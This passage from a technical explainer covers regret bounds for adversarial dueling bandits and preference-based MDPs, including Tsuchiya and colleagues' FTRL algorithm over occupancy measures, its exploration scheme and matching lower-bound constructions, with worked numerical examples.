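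Comparisons lead to a worse regret rate because regret counts both arms, and choosing the opponent at random adds a constant amount of regret in every round. The binary outcome isn't the problem, since one comparison with a random opponent already gives an unbiased estimate of an arm's Borda score. Wu and colleagues note that if regret counted only the first arm, any optimal bandit algorithm could use such comparisons to achieve regret of order √T when preferences are fixed. In their experiment with 128 arms and a million rounds, the regret of a standard bandit algorithm that used random opponents grew linearly.

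### Why no algorithm can do better

Saha and colleagues prove a matching lower bound using two equal groups of arms, one good and one bad. Two arms from the same group are evenly matched, and a good arm beats a bad one with probability 0.9, so good arms have a Borda score of 0.7 and bad arms have 0.3. One good arm, chosen at random, instead beats bad arms with probability 0.9 + ε, which raises its score by ε/2. The learner has to find this arm.

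Only comparisons between a good arm and a bad one help identify the special arm, because a comparison between two good arms is a fair coin toss even if one of them is special. Each of these informative comparisons adds about 0.2 more regret than pairing two good arms. Distinguishing a win probability of 0.9 from one of 0.9 + ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, and there are K/2 candidates. Finding the special arm adds regret on the order of K/ε², while never finding it adds regret on the order of εT. If ε is about (K/T)^(1/3), both are of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3). With this ε, the special arm in the example would win about 92.2% of its comparisons with bad arms, against 90% for the other good arms.

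A full proof must also cover learners that explore only a little and rely on a lucky guess. To do this, Tsuchiya and colleagues add a baseline case with no special arm, which occurs half the time, and count the comparisons involving bad arms that the learner makes in it. If this count is at least on the order of K/ε², the learner already has high regret in the baseline case. If it is lower, the average candidate appears in too few comparisons for the learner to detect when that candidate is special, so the learner behaves almost as it does in the baseline case. It can't select all K/2 candidates often, so it selects most of them only rarely, and its regret is on the order of εT when one of those is special. Their lower bound for problems with transitions uses the same two groups.

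Preferences stay fixed in this construction, so the T^(2/3) rate arises even without an adversary changing them. The construction needs at least three arms. With only two, the informative comparison is between the two candidates, and each such comparison adds only half the gap between their scores to the regret.

Similar rates occur in other problems where the learner must incur extra loss to get useful information. Tsuchiya and colleagues mention hard partial monitoring games, in which the learner sees only limited feedback about its losses.

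### Easier cases

In the worst case, the best arm has only a small advantage over the others, which shrinks as T grows. Saha and colleagues also study a setting with a fixed gap, where preferences may change but the best arm's average score so far always exceeds every other arm's by at least Δ. The learner, which doesn't know Δ, compares random pairs of different arms until one arm is clearly ahead, then pairs that arm with itself. Its regret is of order K/Δ², up to a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can improve the dependence on K and Δ.

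The corresponding regret rate for ordinary bandits with fixed loss distributions is K/Δ, rather than K/Δ². With K = 10 arms and a gap of Δ = 0.1, K/Δ is 100 and K/Δ² is 1,000. Both problems can require about K/Δ² observations, but observing the loss of an arm that is worse by Δ adds only Δ to the regret, whereas an informative comparison can add a constant amount.

Numerical utilities also remove the difficulty. If an arm's chance of winning depends only on the difference in utility, two evenly matched arms must have the same utility and do equally well against every opponent. The two-group construction is then impossible, and the learner can learn about good arms by comparing them with each other. For changing utilities, Saha and colleagues cite earlier work by Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot that achieves a rate of √(KT) when the feedback also reveals the difference in utility, but leave open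 whether the same rate is possible when the learner sees only the winner. For fixed utilities that are linear in d known features, Wu and colleagues show that an existing algorithm using only winners has Borda regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

Changing the objective can also reduce regret. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026) assume that the same arm is the Condorcet winner in every round and measure regret by how often that arm would beat the selected ones. They prove matching upper and lower bounds of order √(KT), even if the other preferences change arbitrarily. Comparisons therefore don't always lead to more regret than observed losses, but they do when the objective is the Borda score and preferences can be arbitrary.

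### Features, drifting preferences and larger comparisons

With thousands of arms, even K^(1/3) is a large factor. Wu and colleagues reduce it by assuming that each pair has d known features and that the probability of winning is an increasing function of a weighted sum of them. The learner doesn't know the weights, but every comparison helps it estimate them, so it can predict results for pairs it has never compared. For fixed preferences, they prove upper and lower bounds of order d^(2/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

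When the number of arms K isn't exponential in d, the upper bound improves to order (d log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3). A bound of the same form holds for changing preferences if the win probabilities are linear in the features. With 1,000 arms and 10 features, this replaces a factor of 10 with one of about 4, ignoring constants. *GL-LowPopArt* (2025) assumes instead that the unknown weights form a low-rank matrix, and its explore-then-commit algorithm also has regret of order T^(2/3). Features can make each comparison more informative, but they don't change the exponent of T.

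Other work replaces the benchmark. Instead of using the best fixed arm, Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, compare the learner with the best arm in each round. If preferences stay fixed within each of L equally long phases, restarting an optimal algorithm at every change gives a regret of order

L × K^(1/3)(T/L)^(2/3) = L^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3).

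Eight phases therefore double the regret. Suk and Agarwal achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors without telling the learner when or how often preferences change, and they prove a matching lower bound. They count a change as significant, and start a new phase, only when every arm has built up substantial regret over some stretch of the current phase, so a brief change in the leading arm need not count. If the best arm changes significantly in a constant fraction of rounds, the bound grows in proportion to T and so gives no useful guarantee.

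Showing more than two arms at once doesn't improve the T^(2/3) rate in the model studied in *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (Gajane, 2024). The learner selects m arms and sees only which one wins, and each arm's chance of winning is based on its average result against the others shown. Gajane proves an upper bound on regret of order (K log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3) and a lower bound of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3). The algorithm fills the m places with copies of just two arms, corrects for copies competing with each other, and then proceeds much like Dueling-EXP3.

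Akash and colleagues extend this work to the case where it isn't known in advance whether preferences are fixed. Their algorithm starts by treating preferences as fixed and gradually eliminates poor arms as candidates, but still uses them as opponents. If any pair's results differ too much from its earlier ones, the algorithm switches permanently to a version of Gajane's algorithm. When preferences change, its regret is of order K√(T log(KT)) + (K log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3).

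For fixed preferences, the regret grows only polylogarithmically with T, but the main term adds K log(KT)/Δᵢ² for every arm i that is worse than the best by Δᵢ. If all the gaps equal Δ, the main term is about K²/Δ², ignoring the logarithm. That is K times the fixed-gap bound of Saha and colleagues, whose simpler algorithm has no guarantee when the gap condition fails.

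## How is a policy optimised when the transitions are known?

A learner that knows the transition kernel can calculate how often any policy visits each state, so it can choose among occupancy measures directly. Algorithm 1 of Tsuchiya and colleagues does this with FTRL. It replaces the arm probabilities of exponential weights with an occupancy measure, and its Borda score estimator still works when the selected pair affects the next state.

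### FTRL over occupancy measures

This approach goes back to Zimin and Neu, whose learner observes the loss of every action it selects. (For the occupancy measure itself, Jin and colleagues credit Altman in 1999 and Neu and colleagues in 2012.) In each episode, the learner chooses the occupancy measure q that minimises

Σ q(s, a) L(s, a) + (1/η) Σ q(s, a) log q(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

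where L(s, a) is the total estimated loss so far. This is the same objective as with a single state, but the flow rule now ties the entries of q together, so the minimiser no longer has a simple formula.

Zimin and Neu update the occupancy measure q in two steps after each episode. The first step multiplies every q(s, a) by e^(−ηℓ̂(s, a)), where ℓ̂ is the latest loss estimate. The result usually breaks the flow rule. For example, after a loss at "engaged" in the two-screen interface, the entries for "engaged" add up to less than the probability flowing in from "start". The second step finds the nearest valid occupancy measure, using relative entropy as the distance. This lowers the probability of the pairs at "start" that often lead to "engaged", so a loss on the second screen changes the choice on the first. The second step amounts to minimising a convex function with one variable per state.

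Zimin and Neu estimate losses as in the bandit case, but divide by q(s, a) instead of the probability of selecting an arm. The noise then adds up to at most SA per episode, and the regret is at most 2√(HSAT log(SA/H)). An earlier bound by Neu and colleagues required every policy to visit every state with probability at least α, and grew in proportion to 1/α. Zimin and Neu don't need this assumption, so their bound also covers deterministic transitions, where most policies never visit most states.

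### Why independent draws no longer work

The Dueling-EXP3 estimate is correct on average only because the algorithm draws its two arms independently. FTRL over occupancy measures instead returns a probability for each pair of arms, so the two arms may be correlated.

A policy that selects (1, 1) and (2, 2) with probability 1/2 each places each item in each position with probability 1/2. If the learner drew the two items independently with these probabilities, it would also select (1, 2) and (2, 1), each a quarter of the time. With a single state this would do no harm, because the expected Borda loss depends only on how often each item appears. In the interface, however, pairs of different items lead from "start" to "engaged" with probability 0.8, and pairs of identical items with probability 0.3. Independent draws would therefore raise the probability of reaching "engaged" from 0.3 to 0.55,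 and the learner would no longer follow the occupancy measure that FTRL chose.

If the learner instead followed the policy exactly and still applied the Dueling-EXP3 formula, it would only ever compare an item with itself, and every outcome would be a fair coin toss. At "engaged", the formula would give both items an average score of 0.5, when their Borda scores are 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing by the true probability of each pair wouldn't help either, since the learner would compare the two items with each other with probability zero.

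The learner also can't limit itself to policies that draw the two arms independently, because online linear optimisation needs a convex set of occupancy measures and these policies don't give one. For example, always selecting (1, 1) and always selecting (2, 2) are both such policies, but an equal mixture of them isn't.

### Reserving some probability for every pair

Algorithm 1 gives every pair some probability at every state. It chooses from a restricted set, which contains only the occupancy measures that satisfy

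q(s, a) ≥ (ρ/A) q(s) for every state s and pair a.

The exploration rate ρ is at most 1/2. The condition requires each pair to have probability at least ρ/A whenever the learner is at a state, but it doesn't force the learner to visit any particular state. The condition is linear in q, so the restricted set is still a polytope.

Any policy πₜ from this set is a mixture of two parts:

πₜ(a | s) = ρ/A + (1 − ρ) σₜ(a | s).

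The first part selects a pair uniformly at random. The second, σₜ, is the residual policy, which is whatever remains of πₜ after removing the uniform part and rescaling. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. The learner uses FTRL to choose an occupancy measure qₜ from the restricted set, and computes the policy πₜ and the residual policy σₜ.
2. At each state it visits, it tosses a coin Z, which is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise.
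3. If Z = 1, it makes a uniform comparison, drawing both arms uniformly and independently. If Z = 0, it draws a pair from σₜ.
4. After the episode, it estimates Borda scores from the uniform comparisons alone and adds the resulting loss estimates to its totals.

With two items and ρ = 0.1, each pair must have a probability of at least 0.025. Applying this minimum at every state changes the half-and-half policy above into one that selects (1, 1) and (2, 2) with probability 0.475 each, and (1, 2) and (2, 1) with probability 0.025 each. The new policy's residual policy is the original half-and-half policy. The new policy reaches "engaged" with probability 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.325.

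The learner uses the coin only to identify which of its draws came from the uniform part of πₜ. The coin adds no exploration beyond what πₜ already contains, so the learner still selects every pair and visits every state with exactly the probabilities in πₜ and qₜ, respectively.

### An unbiased estimate from uniform comparisons

Suppose the learner visits state s in episode t and makes a uniform comparison there. Let o be the outcome, which is 1 if the left arm wins and 0 if it loses. The estimate of the shifted Borda score bₜ(s, i) = Bₜ(s, i) − 1 is

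b̂ₜ(s, i) = K · 1[left arm = i] · (o − 1) / (ρ qₜ(s)),

where 1[left arm = i] is 1 if arm i is on the left and 0 otherwise. At states where the learner made no uniform comparison, the estimate is zero for every arm. The estimated loss of a pair (i, j) is −½(b̂ₜ(s, i) + b̂ₜ(s, j)).

To see that the estimate is correct on average, multiply the probabilities of the events it depends on. The learner visits s with probability qₜ(s). It tosses the coin after arriving, so Z = 1 with probability ρ regardless of how it got there. Arm i is then on the left with probability 1/K, and the opponent is uniformly random, so the average of o − 1 is Bₜ(s, i) − 1. Therefore

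E[b̂ₜ(s, i)] = qₜ(s) · ρ · (1/K) · K (Bₜ(s, i) − 1) / (ρ qₜ(s)) = bₜ(s, i).

Everything except the score cancels. The argument uses the transition kernel only once, to calculate qₜ(s).

In the example, suppose item 2 is on the left in a uniform comparison at "engaged" and loses. The estimate for item 2 is −2/(0.1 × 0.325), or about −61.5. The estimated losses are then 61.5 for (2, 2), 30.8 for each of the two mixed pairs and 0 for (1, 1). Item 2 loses in this way in 0.325 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 1.1%, of episodes, and its estimate is zero in all others. The estimate averages −0.7, which matches the Borda score of 0.3.

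Algorithm 1 ignores the outcomes of all comparisons it makes under the residual policy, which with ρ = 0.1 is 90% of them. The learner could use them by dividing each result by the probability of the pair it selected:

1[left arm = i] · (o − 1) / (K πₜ(a | s) qₜ(s)).

This is the average of the original estimate over the coin, given the pair and the outcome, so it is also unbiased, and its second moment (the average of its square) is never larger than the original's. But the worst-case bound stays the same, so ignoring those comparisons doesn't change the regret rate.

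Subtracting 1 from the outcome makes every estimated loss zero or positive, so the FTRL inequality holds however large the estimates are. The proof uses e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, which holds for every x ≥ 0, whereas the corresponding inequality for e^x fails when x is large. Saha and colleagues work with positive scores, and their analysis requires η times any estimate to be at most 1. They can guarantee this because no estimate exceeds K/γ². Here the estimates have no such limit, because qₜ(s) can be arbitrarily small.

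### Why rare states do little harm

Dividing by the visit probability can make the estimates extremely noisy. With K = 3, ρ = 0.1 and a state that the learner visits in 1% of episodes, a nonzero estimate has size

K/(ρ qₜ(s)) = 3/(0.1 × 0.01) = 3,000.

Suppose this state has the cyclic preferences from the earlier example, where arm 1 has a Borda score of 0.6. The estimate for arm 1 is −3,000 in about one episode in 7,500 and zero in the rest, which gives the correct average of −0.4 and a second moment of 1,200. For any arm and any preferences, the second moment is at most K/(ρ qₜ(s)), which is 3,000 here.

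The FTRL inequality multiplies the squared loss estimate for each pair by qₜ(s, a), and these weights add up to qₜ(s) over all pairs at the state. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the estimated loss of a pair also has a second moment of at most 3,000. The state therefore adds at most 0.01 × 3,000 = 30 = K/ρ to the noise in each episode. For a state that the learner visits in every episode, the bound on the second moment is a hundred times smaller and the weight is a hundred times larger, so the state also adds at most 30. Over all states, the noise is at most SK/ρ per episode.

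The best policy in hindsight may visit the rare state in every episode, which makes its estimated loss very noisy. This noise doesn't affect the bound on expected regret, where the best policy's estimated loss enters only through its average, but it would matter for a bound that holds with high probability.

A learner can discover a good state that it almost never visits. During the long stretches without a uniform comparison at that state, its estimated losses stay at zero while those elsewhere keep growing. FTRL therefore raises the probability of pairs that lead to the state, until the learner visits it often enough to find out whether its losses are actually low.

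### What exploration costs

The best single policy π⋆ usually isn't in the restricted set, because it selects one pair at each state. The proof therefore compares the learner with a policy π_ρ, which follows π⋆ except that at each state it makes a uniform comparison with probability ρ. If q_ρ is its occupancy measure, the regret splits into two parts:

Reg_T = Σ ⟨qₜ − q_ρ, ℓₜ⟩ + Σ ⟨q_ρ − q⋆, ℓₜ⟩, summed over the T episodes.

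The first part is the regret of FTRL within the restricted set. The second is the extra loss from restricting the set, which is at most ρH² per episode. An episode has H steps, so the chance that π_ρ makes at least one uniform comparison is at most ρH. If it makes none, it behaves exactly like π⋆. Otherwise, it may reach bad states for the rest of the episode, but its extra loss can't exceed H.

In the interface, the best policy shows (1, 2) and then (1, 1), for a loss of 0.84. With ρ = 0.1, π_ρ reaches "engaged" with probability 0.775 instead of 0.8, and its average loss there is 0.32 instead of 0.30. Its total loss is 0.8605, so exploring adds about 0.02 per episode, much less than the bound of 0.4. Most of the increase comes from showing worse pairs to engaged users, and about a fifth comes from engaging fewer users.

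The second factor of H comes entirely from the effect of pairs on later states. If the next state doesn't depend on the pair, a uniform comparison affects the loss only at the state where the learner makes it, so exploring adds at most ρH to the loss per episode (Tsuchiya et al.).

### The regret bound

What remains is the cost of starting from a spread-out decision. The occupancy measure is a probability distribution within each layer, and a distribution over at most SA entries has an entropy of at most log(SA). With H layers, this gives a term of H log(SA)/η. The expected regret is therefore at most

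H log(SA)/η + ηSKT/(2ρ) + ρH²T.

A larger exploration rate reduces the second term and increases the third. Setting ρ = √(ηSK)/H makes the third term H√(ηSK)T and the second half of that, so the bound becomes

H log(SA)/η + 1.5 H√(ηSK) T.

Now a larger learning rate reduces the first term and increases the second. With η = (log(SA)/(T√(SK)))^(2/3), the total is

2.5 (H³SK log(SA))^(1/3) T^(2/3).

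This is Theorem 1 of Tsuchiya and colleagues, up to the constant. If T is so small that the formula for ρ gives more than 1/2, the learner sets ρ = 1/2, and the guarantee is no better than the trivial bound HT.

For example, with H = 5, S = 50, K = 10 and a million episodes, η is about 0.00005 and ρ is about 0.032, so roughly 3% of comparisons are uniform.

| Term | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
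| H log(SA)/η | starting from a spread-out decision | 810,000 |
| ηSKT/(2ρ) | noise in the estimates | 405,000 |
| ρH²T | uniform comparisons | 810,000 |

The total is about 2.0 million, compared with a largest possible regret of HT = 5 million. The bound falls from 41% of HT after a million episodes to 4% after a billion. If the learner observed losses, Zimin and Neu's bound for the same problem would be about 830,000 after a million episodes and 0.5% of HT after a billion.

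Zimin and Neu's bound contains the number of actions, A = K², because the losses of different actions in their problem may be unrelated. The noise term for comparisons contains K, the number of arms, instead of K² because the Borda losses of all K² pairs at a state depend on only K scores.

### The 2025 algorithm

The first version of the paper also used FTRL over occupancy measures, but it explored in separate episodes. In each episode, the learner explored with probability γ. To explore, it picked one of the S states uniformly at random and followed the policy most likely to reach that state. If it got there, it made one uniform comparison, and the estimates ignored the rest of the episode. In the other episodes, it followed the FTRL policy and learned nothing about preferences.

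Steering was meant to handle rare states. Let r(s) be the highest probability of visiting s under any policy. The learner collected a comparison from s with probability γr(s)/S per episode, so the second moment of its estimate was at most SK/(γr(s)). The FTRL policy visits s with probability at most r(s), so after weighting by that probability, each state contributed at most SK/γ, and all S states together at most S²K/γ. That is S times the noise of the new algorithm at the same exploration rate, because each exploratory episode targeted only one of the S states.

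Exploring was cheaper, however. An exploratory episode could add at most H to the regret, so the cost was γH per episode, where the new algorithm pays up to ρH². Balancing the terms gave a regret of order

(H²S²K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

The new bound replaces one factor of S inside the cube root with H, which makes it smaller by a factor of (S/H)^(1/3). Since H is never larger than S, the new rate is never worse. In the example with 50 states and 5 steps, the factor is about 2.2, and with 5,000 states it would be 10.

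The improvement comes from exploring in whichever states the learner visits. It collects uniform comparisons in each state in proportion to how often its policy visits that state. FTRL weights errors in the same proportions, so the learner doesn't need to make a special effort to reach states that its policy rarely visits.

### Measured regret

Tsuchiya and colleagues ran Algorithm 1 on small problems built to be hard for any learner. The problems had three steps, six arms and six states (counting the terminal one), and the runs lasted 300,000, one million and three million episodes. Regret grew roughly as T^0.65, close to the predicted exponent of 2/3. However, the exponent was fitted to only three values of T, and the preferences differed for each because the hardest gap between arms shrinks as T grows.

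Separate runs of 20,000 episodes tested problems of different sizes. Dividing the bound by HT leaves (SK log(SA)/T)^(1/3), so the regret per step should increase with S and K but not with H. The measured regret per step did increase with the numbers of states and arms, and it changed little as the horizon went from 3 to 17 with the number of states held fixed.

All these runs used a learning rate 64 times the value from the theorem, a multiplier chosen because it gave low regret in preliminary runs. The theoretical value is evidently very conservative, at least on problems this small.

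## How much regret can no algorithm avoid?

Algorithm 1 keeps regret within order (H³SK)^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Showing that no other algorithm could do much better requires a problem that is hard for all of them, and Theorem 3 of Tsuchiya and colleagues provides one. If H ≥ 3, K ≥ 5 and S ≥ 2H, then for any algorithm and any number of episodes there is a state-wise PbMDP on which the expected regret is at least a constant times

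min{HT, (H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3)}.

In this theorem, S includes the terminal state, which affects only the constant. The learner knows the transition kernel and the preferences are fixed, so neither unknown transitions nor changing preferences cause the regret.

The hard problem extends the single-state one, where an algorithm must compare good arms with bad ones to tell the good ones apart. The transitions in the extended problem make each such comparison add far more regret.

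### Chains of states with a penalty

After the start state, the problem splits into M parallel chains, where M is about S/(2H). Whatever pair the learner selects at the start, it enters a chain chosen uniformly at random and stays in it until the episode ends. In each layer, a chain has two states, an ordinary state and a penalty state. The learner enters at an ordinary state and moves as follows:

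- In the first half of the chain, a pair of two good arms leads from an ordinary state to the next ordinary state. A pair containing a bad arm leads to a penalty state.
- In the second half, an ordinary state leads to the next ordinary state whatever the pair.
- A penalty state always leads to another penalty state, until the episode ends.

The preferences at ordinary states come from the two-group construction of Saha and colleagues, where a good arm beats a bad one with probability 0.9. If K is even, good arms have a Borda score of 0.7 and bad arms have a score of 0.3. At penalty states all arms are evenly matched, so every pair has a loss of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for two good arms at an ordinary state.

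The learner knows all of this except which ordinary states in the first half have a special arm, and which arm it is. Before the first episode, a fair coin toss for each of these states determines whether it has one. The special arm is a randomly chosen good arm that beats bad arms with probability 0.9 + 2ε instead of 0.9. This raises its Borda score by ε, so the best choice at that state is to pair the special arm with itself.

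For example, with H = 5, S = 50 and K = 10, there are 6 chains. Each has four layers, two in each half, so 12 states may have a special arm. Leaving out the tiny effect of special arms, the losses in one episode are:

| Where the learner compares a good arm with a bad one | Losses at the five steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.5 |
| layer 1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.3 |
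| layer 2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.1 |
| layer 3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.7 |

The comparison in layer 3 adds only 0.2 to the total, as it would with a single state, but the learner already knows the preferences there. The useful comparisons, in layers 1 and 2, add 0.8 and 0.6. With a horizon of 101, a useful comparison would add between 10.2 and 20. In general, the extra loss from a useful comparison is proportional to H. In the two-screen interface, one unappealing item makes the user idle for the rest of the visit.

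The second half of each chain ensures that every useful comparison adds a lot of regret. Without it, the learner could explore in the last layer and add little regret, because the episode is almost over. The penalty states must give no information for a similar reason. If the learner could keep learning about good arms there, it could make many useful comparisons while incurring only one penalty. Because it can't, each episode contains at most one useful comparison.

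### Paying to learn or paying for ignorance

Consider one state that may have a special arm, and ignore constants. As in the single-state problem, finding the special arm among the K/2 candidates takes about K/ε² comparisons with bad arms. Here, each adds about H to the regret, for a total of

HK/ε².

A learner that never finds the special arm loses about ε on every visit. Each chain comes up in T/M episodes, or about HT/S, so ignorance adds

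εHT/S.

The learner can choose the cheaper of the two, so the problem is hardest when they are equal, which happens when ε = (SK/T)^(1/3). The number of states that may have a special arm is about S/4, so over all of them the regret is of order

S × εHT/S = εHT = H(SK)^(1/3)T^(2/3) = (H³SK)^(1/3)T^(2/3).

Win probabilities can't exceed 1, so the proof keeps ε at or below 1/40. If T is smaller than about SK, this limit applies and the regret is of order HT, the other term in the theorem. During those early episodes, no algorithm can guarantee more than a constant-factor improvement on the largest possible regret.

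The theorem's conditions make this construction possible. A chain needs at least one layer in each half, which requires H ≥ 3, and S ≥ 2H ensures at least one full chain. Some condition on S is necessary because if every layer had only one state, the learner's choices couldn't affect where it went, and it could achieve a lower regret rate.

### The change of measure

The argument so far assumes that a learner either studies a state thoroughly or learns nothing about it. Real algorithms can also learn partially about a state, and what they observe at one state may influence what they do at another. The proof handles both possibilities by comparing two versions of the problem that differ only in the preferences at one state. In the baseline version that state has no special arm, and in the other version arm m is special.

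A learner can distinguish the two versions only through comparisons between arm m and bad arms at that state, because no other observations differ in probability. Arm m is slightly more likely to win each of these comparisons in one version than in the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence the outcomes provide for telling the versions apart, and each comparison adds at most 85ε² to it. Pinsker's inequality then limits how differently the learner can behave, since the probability of any event can differ between the versions by at most the square root of half the total divergence.

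This step, called a change of measure, uses probabilities calculated in one version to draw conclusions about the other. Here it limits how much more often the learner can select the pair (m, m) when m is special than in the baseline version.

In the baseline version, nothing distinguishes the candidates, so the learner can't favour all of them at once. With 10 arms there are five candidates. On average over these five, the learner selects (m, m) in at most a fifth of the episodes that enter the chain. If it makes B comparisons involving bad arms at the state, the average candidate takes part in at most B/5 of them. The average share of episodes in which it selects the right pair when there is a special arm is therefore at most

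1/5 + √(85ε²B/10).

Suppose T is one million, so each of the 6 chains comes up in about 167,000 episodes, and let ε = 0.0053. A learner that makes 100 such comparisons at a state selects the right pair in at most 36% of those episodes on average. With 1,000 comparisons, the limit is 69%. Every other pair loses at least ε/2 relative to the right one, and a visit to the penalty state loses even more, so a learner that makes few comparisons at a state has regret of order εT/M there.

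### Combining the two costs

The remaining step is to show that the learner can't avoid high regret by making a moderate number of comparisons. Tsuchiya and colleagues derive two lower bounds on the same regret, averaged over the random placement of special arms. The first counts only losses in the first half of the chains. It starts at order εT/M per state and drops by an amount proportional to √B as the learner makes more comparisons. The second counts only losses in the second half, where each comparison with a bad arm in the first half adds at least 0.2 per remaining layer, so this bound grows in proportion to B.

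Adding them gives a lower bound on twice the regret. The learner can choose B to minimize this sum, but if ε is at most a small constant times (SK/T)^(1/3), the sum is still of order εT/M. In the example, the best B is about 110 comparisons per state. Summing over states gives the theorem for the average over random placements. At least one fixed placement must have regret at least as large as the average, and that placement is the hard problem for the algorithm.

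The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in H, S, K and T, up to a logarithmic factor, but the constants in the lower-bound proof are small. With ε chosen to give the largest bound, the example guarantees a regret of only about 400 after a million episodes. The upper bound for Algorithm 1 with the same H, S, K and T is about 2.0 million, roughly 5,000 times as large. Even a learner that ignored every outcome and always selected (1, 1) would have an average regret of only about 4,300 on this instance, because the special arms are only slightly better than the others.

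### When the pair doesn't affect the next state

Part of this regret disappears if the next state depends only on the current state and not on the pair. The policy then has no effect on how often each state is visited, so the problem becomes a separate dueling bandit at each state. A comparison with a bad arm adds a constant amount of regret instead of an amount proportional to H.

For this case, Tsuchiya and colleagues prove matching bounds of order

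min{HT, (H²SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3)}

up to a logarithmic factor, where the lower bound needs only H ≥ 2 and K ≥ 5. The algorithm for the upper bound (Proposition 20) runs one copy of Dueling-EXP3 at each state. A copy uses only the comparisons from its own state and updates only after a visit. Since it doesn't know how many visits to expect, it works in phases of doubling length and resets its parameters for each one.

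If a state has visit probability q(s), its copy has regret of order K^(1/3)(q(s)T)^(2/3). The visit probabilities add up to H, and the sum of their 2/3 powers is largest when they are all equal to H/S. Adding up the regret of all copies therefore gives at most

S × K^(1/3)(HT/S)^(2/3) = (H²SK)^(1/3)T^(2/3),

ignoring the logarithm. The algorithm never uses the transition kernel, so in this special case the learner loses nothing in the rate by not knowing it. If it does know the kernel, Algorithm 1 also achieves this rate with different parameters.

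The lower bound (Theorem 21) uses layers of equally many states, with uniformly random transitions between them and special arms placed at random as before. The same balance of costs explains both rates:

| | Pair affects the next state | Pair has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regret from one useful comparison | order H | constant |
| Useful comparisons needed per state | K/ε² | K/ε² |
| Hardest ε | (SK/T)^(1/3) | (SK/(HT))^(1/3) |
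| Total regret | (H³SK)^(1/3)T^(2/3) | (H²SK)^(1/3)T^(2/3) |

The regret rate is H^(1/3) times larger when the compared pairs affect the next state. This factor is about 1.7 for a horizon of 5 and 10 for a horizon of 1,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner whose pairs affect the next state needs H times as many episodes to reach the same average regret per episode.

This extra regret doesn't arise when the learner observes losses and knows the transitions. The 2025 version of the paper includes a lower bound of order √(HSAT) for that problem, and its proof also uses uniformly random transitions that ignore the learner's action. Zimin and Neu's algorithm matches this rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for any transitions. Worst-case regret therefore doesn't grow any faster when actions affect the next state, plausibly because a learner that observes losses doesn't have to keep selecting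 options it knows to be bad.

### How the bound changed between versions

The 2025 version had a lower bound of order (H²SK)^(1/3)T^(2/3) for comparisons as well, again using uniformly random transitions. This was smaller than its upper bound by a factor of S^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. Tsuchiya and colleagues then believed the lower bound could not be improved, and suggested looking for better algorithms or a more careful analysis.

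They were right that the upper bound could be lowered, and the revision lowers it by a factor of (S/H)^(1/3). It also raises the lower bound by a factor of H^(1/3), and together these changes close the gap of S^(1/3). The old lower bound is still the correct rate when transitions do not depend on the pair. It was too small for the general problem because, in its hard instance, a comparison could add regret only in the step in which the learner made it. The authors state in the revision that AI models helped to improve both bounds.

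### What follows when transitions are unknown

Not knowing the transition kernel can't reduce a learner's worst-case regret, since a learner that knows the kernel can ignore it. The lower bound of order (H³SK)^(1/3)T^(2/3) therefore also applies when the kernel is unknown, under the same conditions on H, K and S.

For unknown transitions, however, the upper bound of Tsuchiya and colleagues has two extra terms, one that grows as √T and one that grows logarithmically with T. Theorem 3 doesn't show that either is necessary, because all the difficulty in its hard problem comes from the preferences and would remain even if the learner knew the kernel. Showing that the extra terms are necessary would require a problem in which learning the kernel itself causes substantial regret. The paper leaves open whether a better algorithm could remove them. With enough episodes the T^(2/3) term is larger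 than both, so the question matters mainly when T is moderate compared with the numbers of states and arms.

How much regret comes from having to learn the transitions is unsettled even when feedback is much richer. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) studies the setting where the transition kernel is unknown but the rewards of all states and actions are revealed after every episode. The best earlier bounds had leading terms of order HS√(AT) and H³√(SAT). The paper reduces the leading term to √(H³SAT), which is still √H times the standard lower bound of H√(SAT).

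The √T term for comparisons is HSK√T, up to logarithmic factors. Since A = K², this equals HS√(AT), one of the two leading terms that Schlisselberg and colleagues improved on. The term may therefore be larger than necessary for comparisons too, but their result doesn't prove this, because their algorithm relies on every reward being observed.

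## How does the learner represent transitions it does not know?

Algorithm 1 uses the transition kernel to define the set of occupancy measures FTRL may choose from and to compute the visit probability qₜ(s), by which the learner divides its estimates. A learner that doesn't know the kernel needs substitutes for both. Tsuchiya and colleagues build them from a transition confidence set, which is the set of kernels consistent with the transitions observed so far. They follow a construction that Jin and colleagues developed for observed losses.

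Transitions are easier to learn than preferences. The transition kernel is the same in every episode, so the learner can pool all its observations. It also sees a next state after every pair it selects, so all H steps of an episode provide data about transitions, whereas only uniform comparisons contribute to its estimates of Borda scores.

### Counts and epochs

The learner keeps two kinds of count. N(s, a) is the number of times it has selected pair a at state s, and M(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that s′ came next. Their ratio is the empirical kernel:

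P̄(s′ | s, a) = M(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

If the learner has never selected the pair, it divides by 1 instead of 0.

The learner divides the T episodes into epochs and updates the empirical kernel only when a new epoch begins. An epoch ends after the episode in which some pair's count reaches twice its value at the start of the epoch. A pair that starts with 400 visits triggers this at 800, and a pair the learner has never selected triggers it on its first visit.

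Doubling keeps the number of updates small. In a million episodes, one pair at one state can end at most 20 epochs, so a problem with 10 states and 9 pairs needs at most 1,800 updates. The estimates also never get badly out of date, because each one always uses more than half the samples collected so far for its pair and state. FTRL continues across epochs without restarting, and the learner still chooses a new policy in every episode.

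### An interval for each next state

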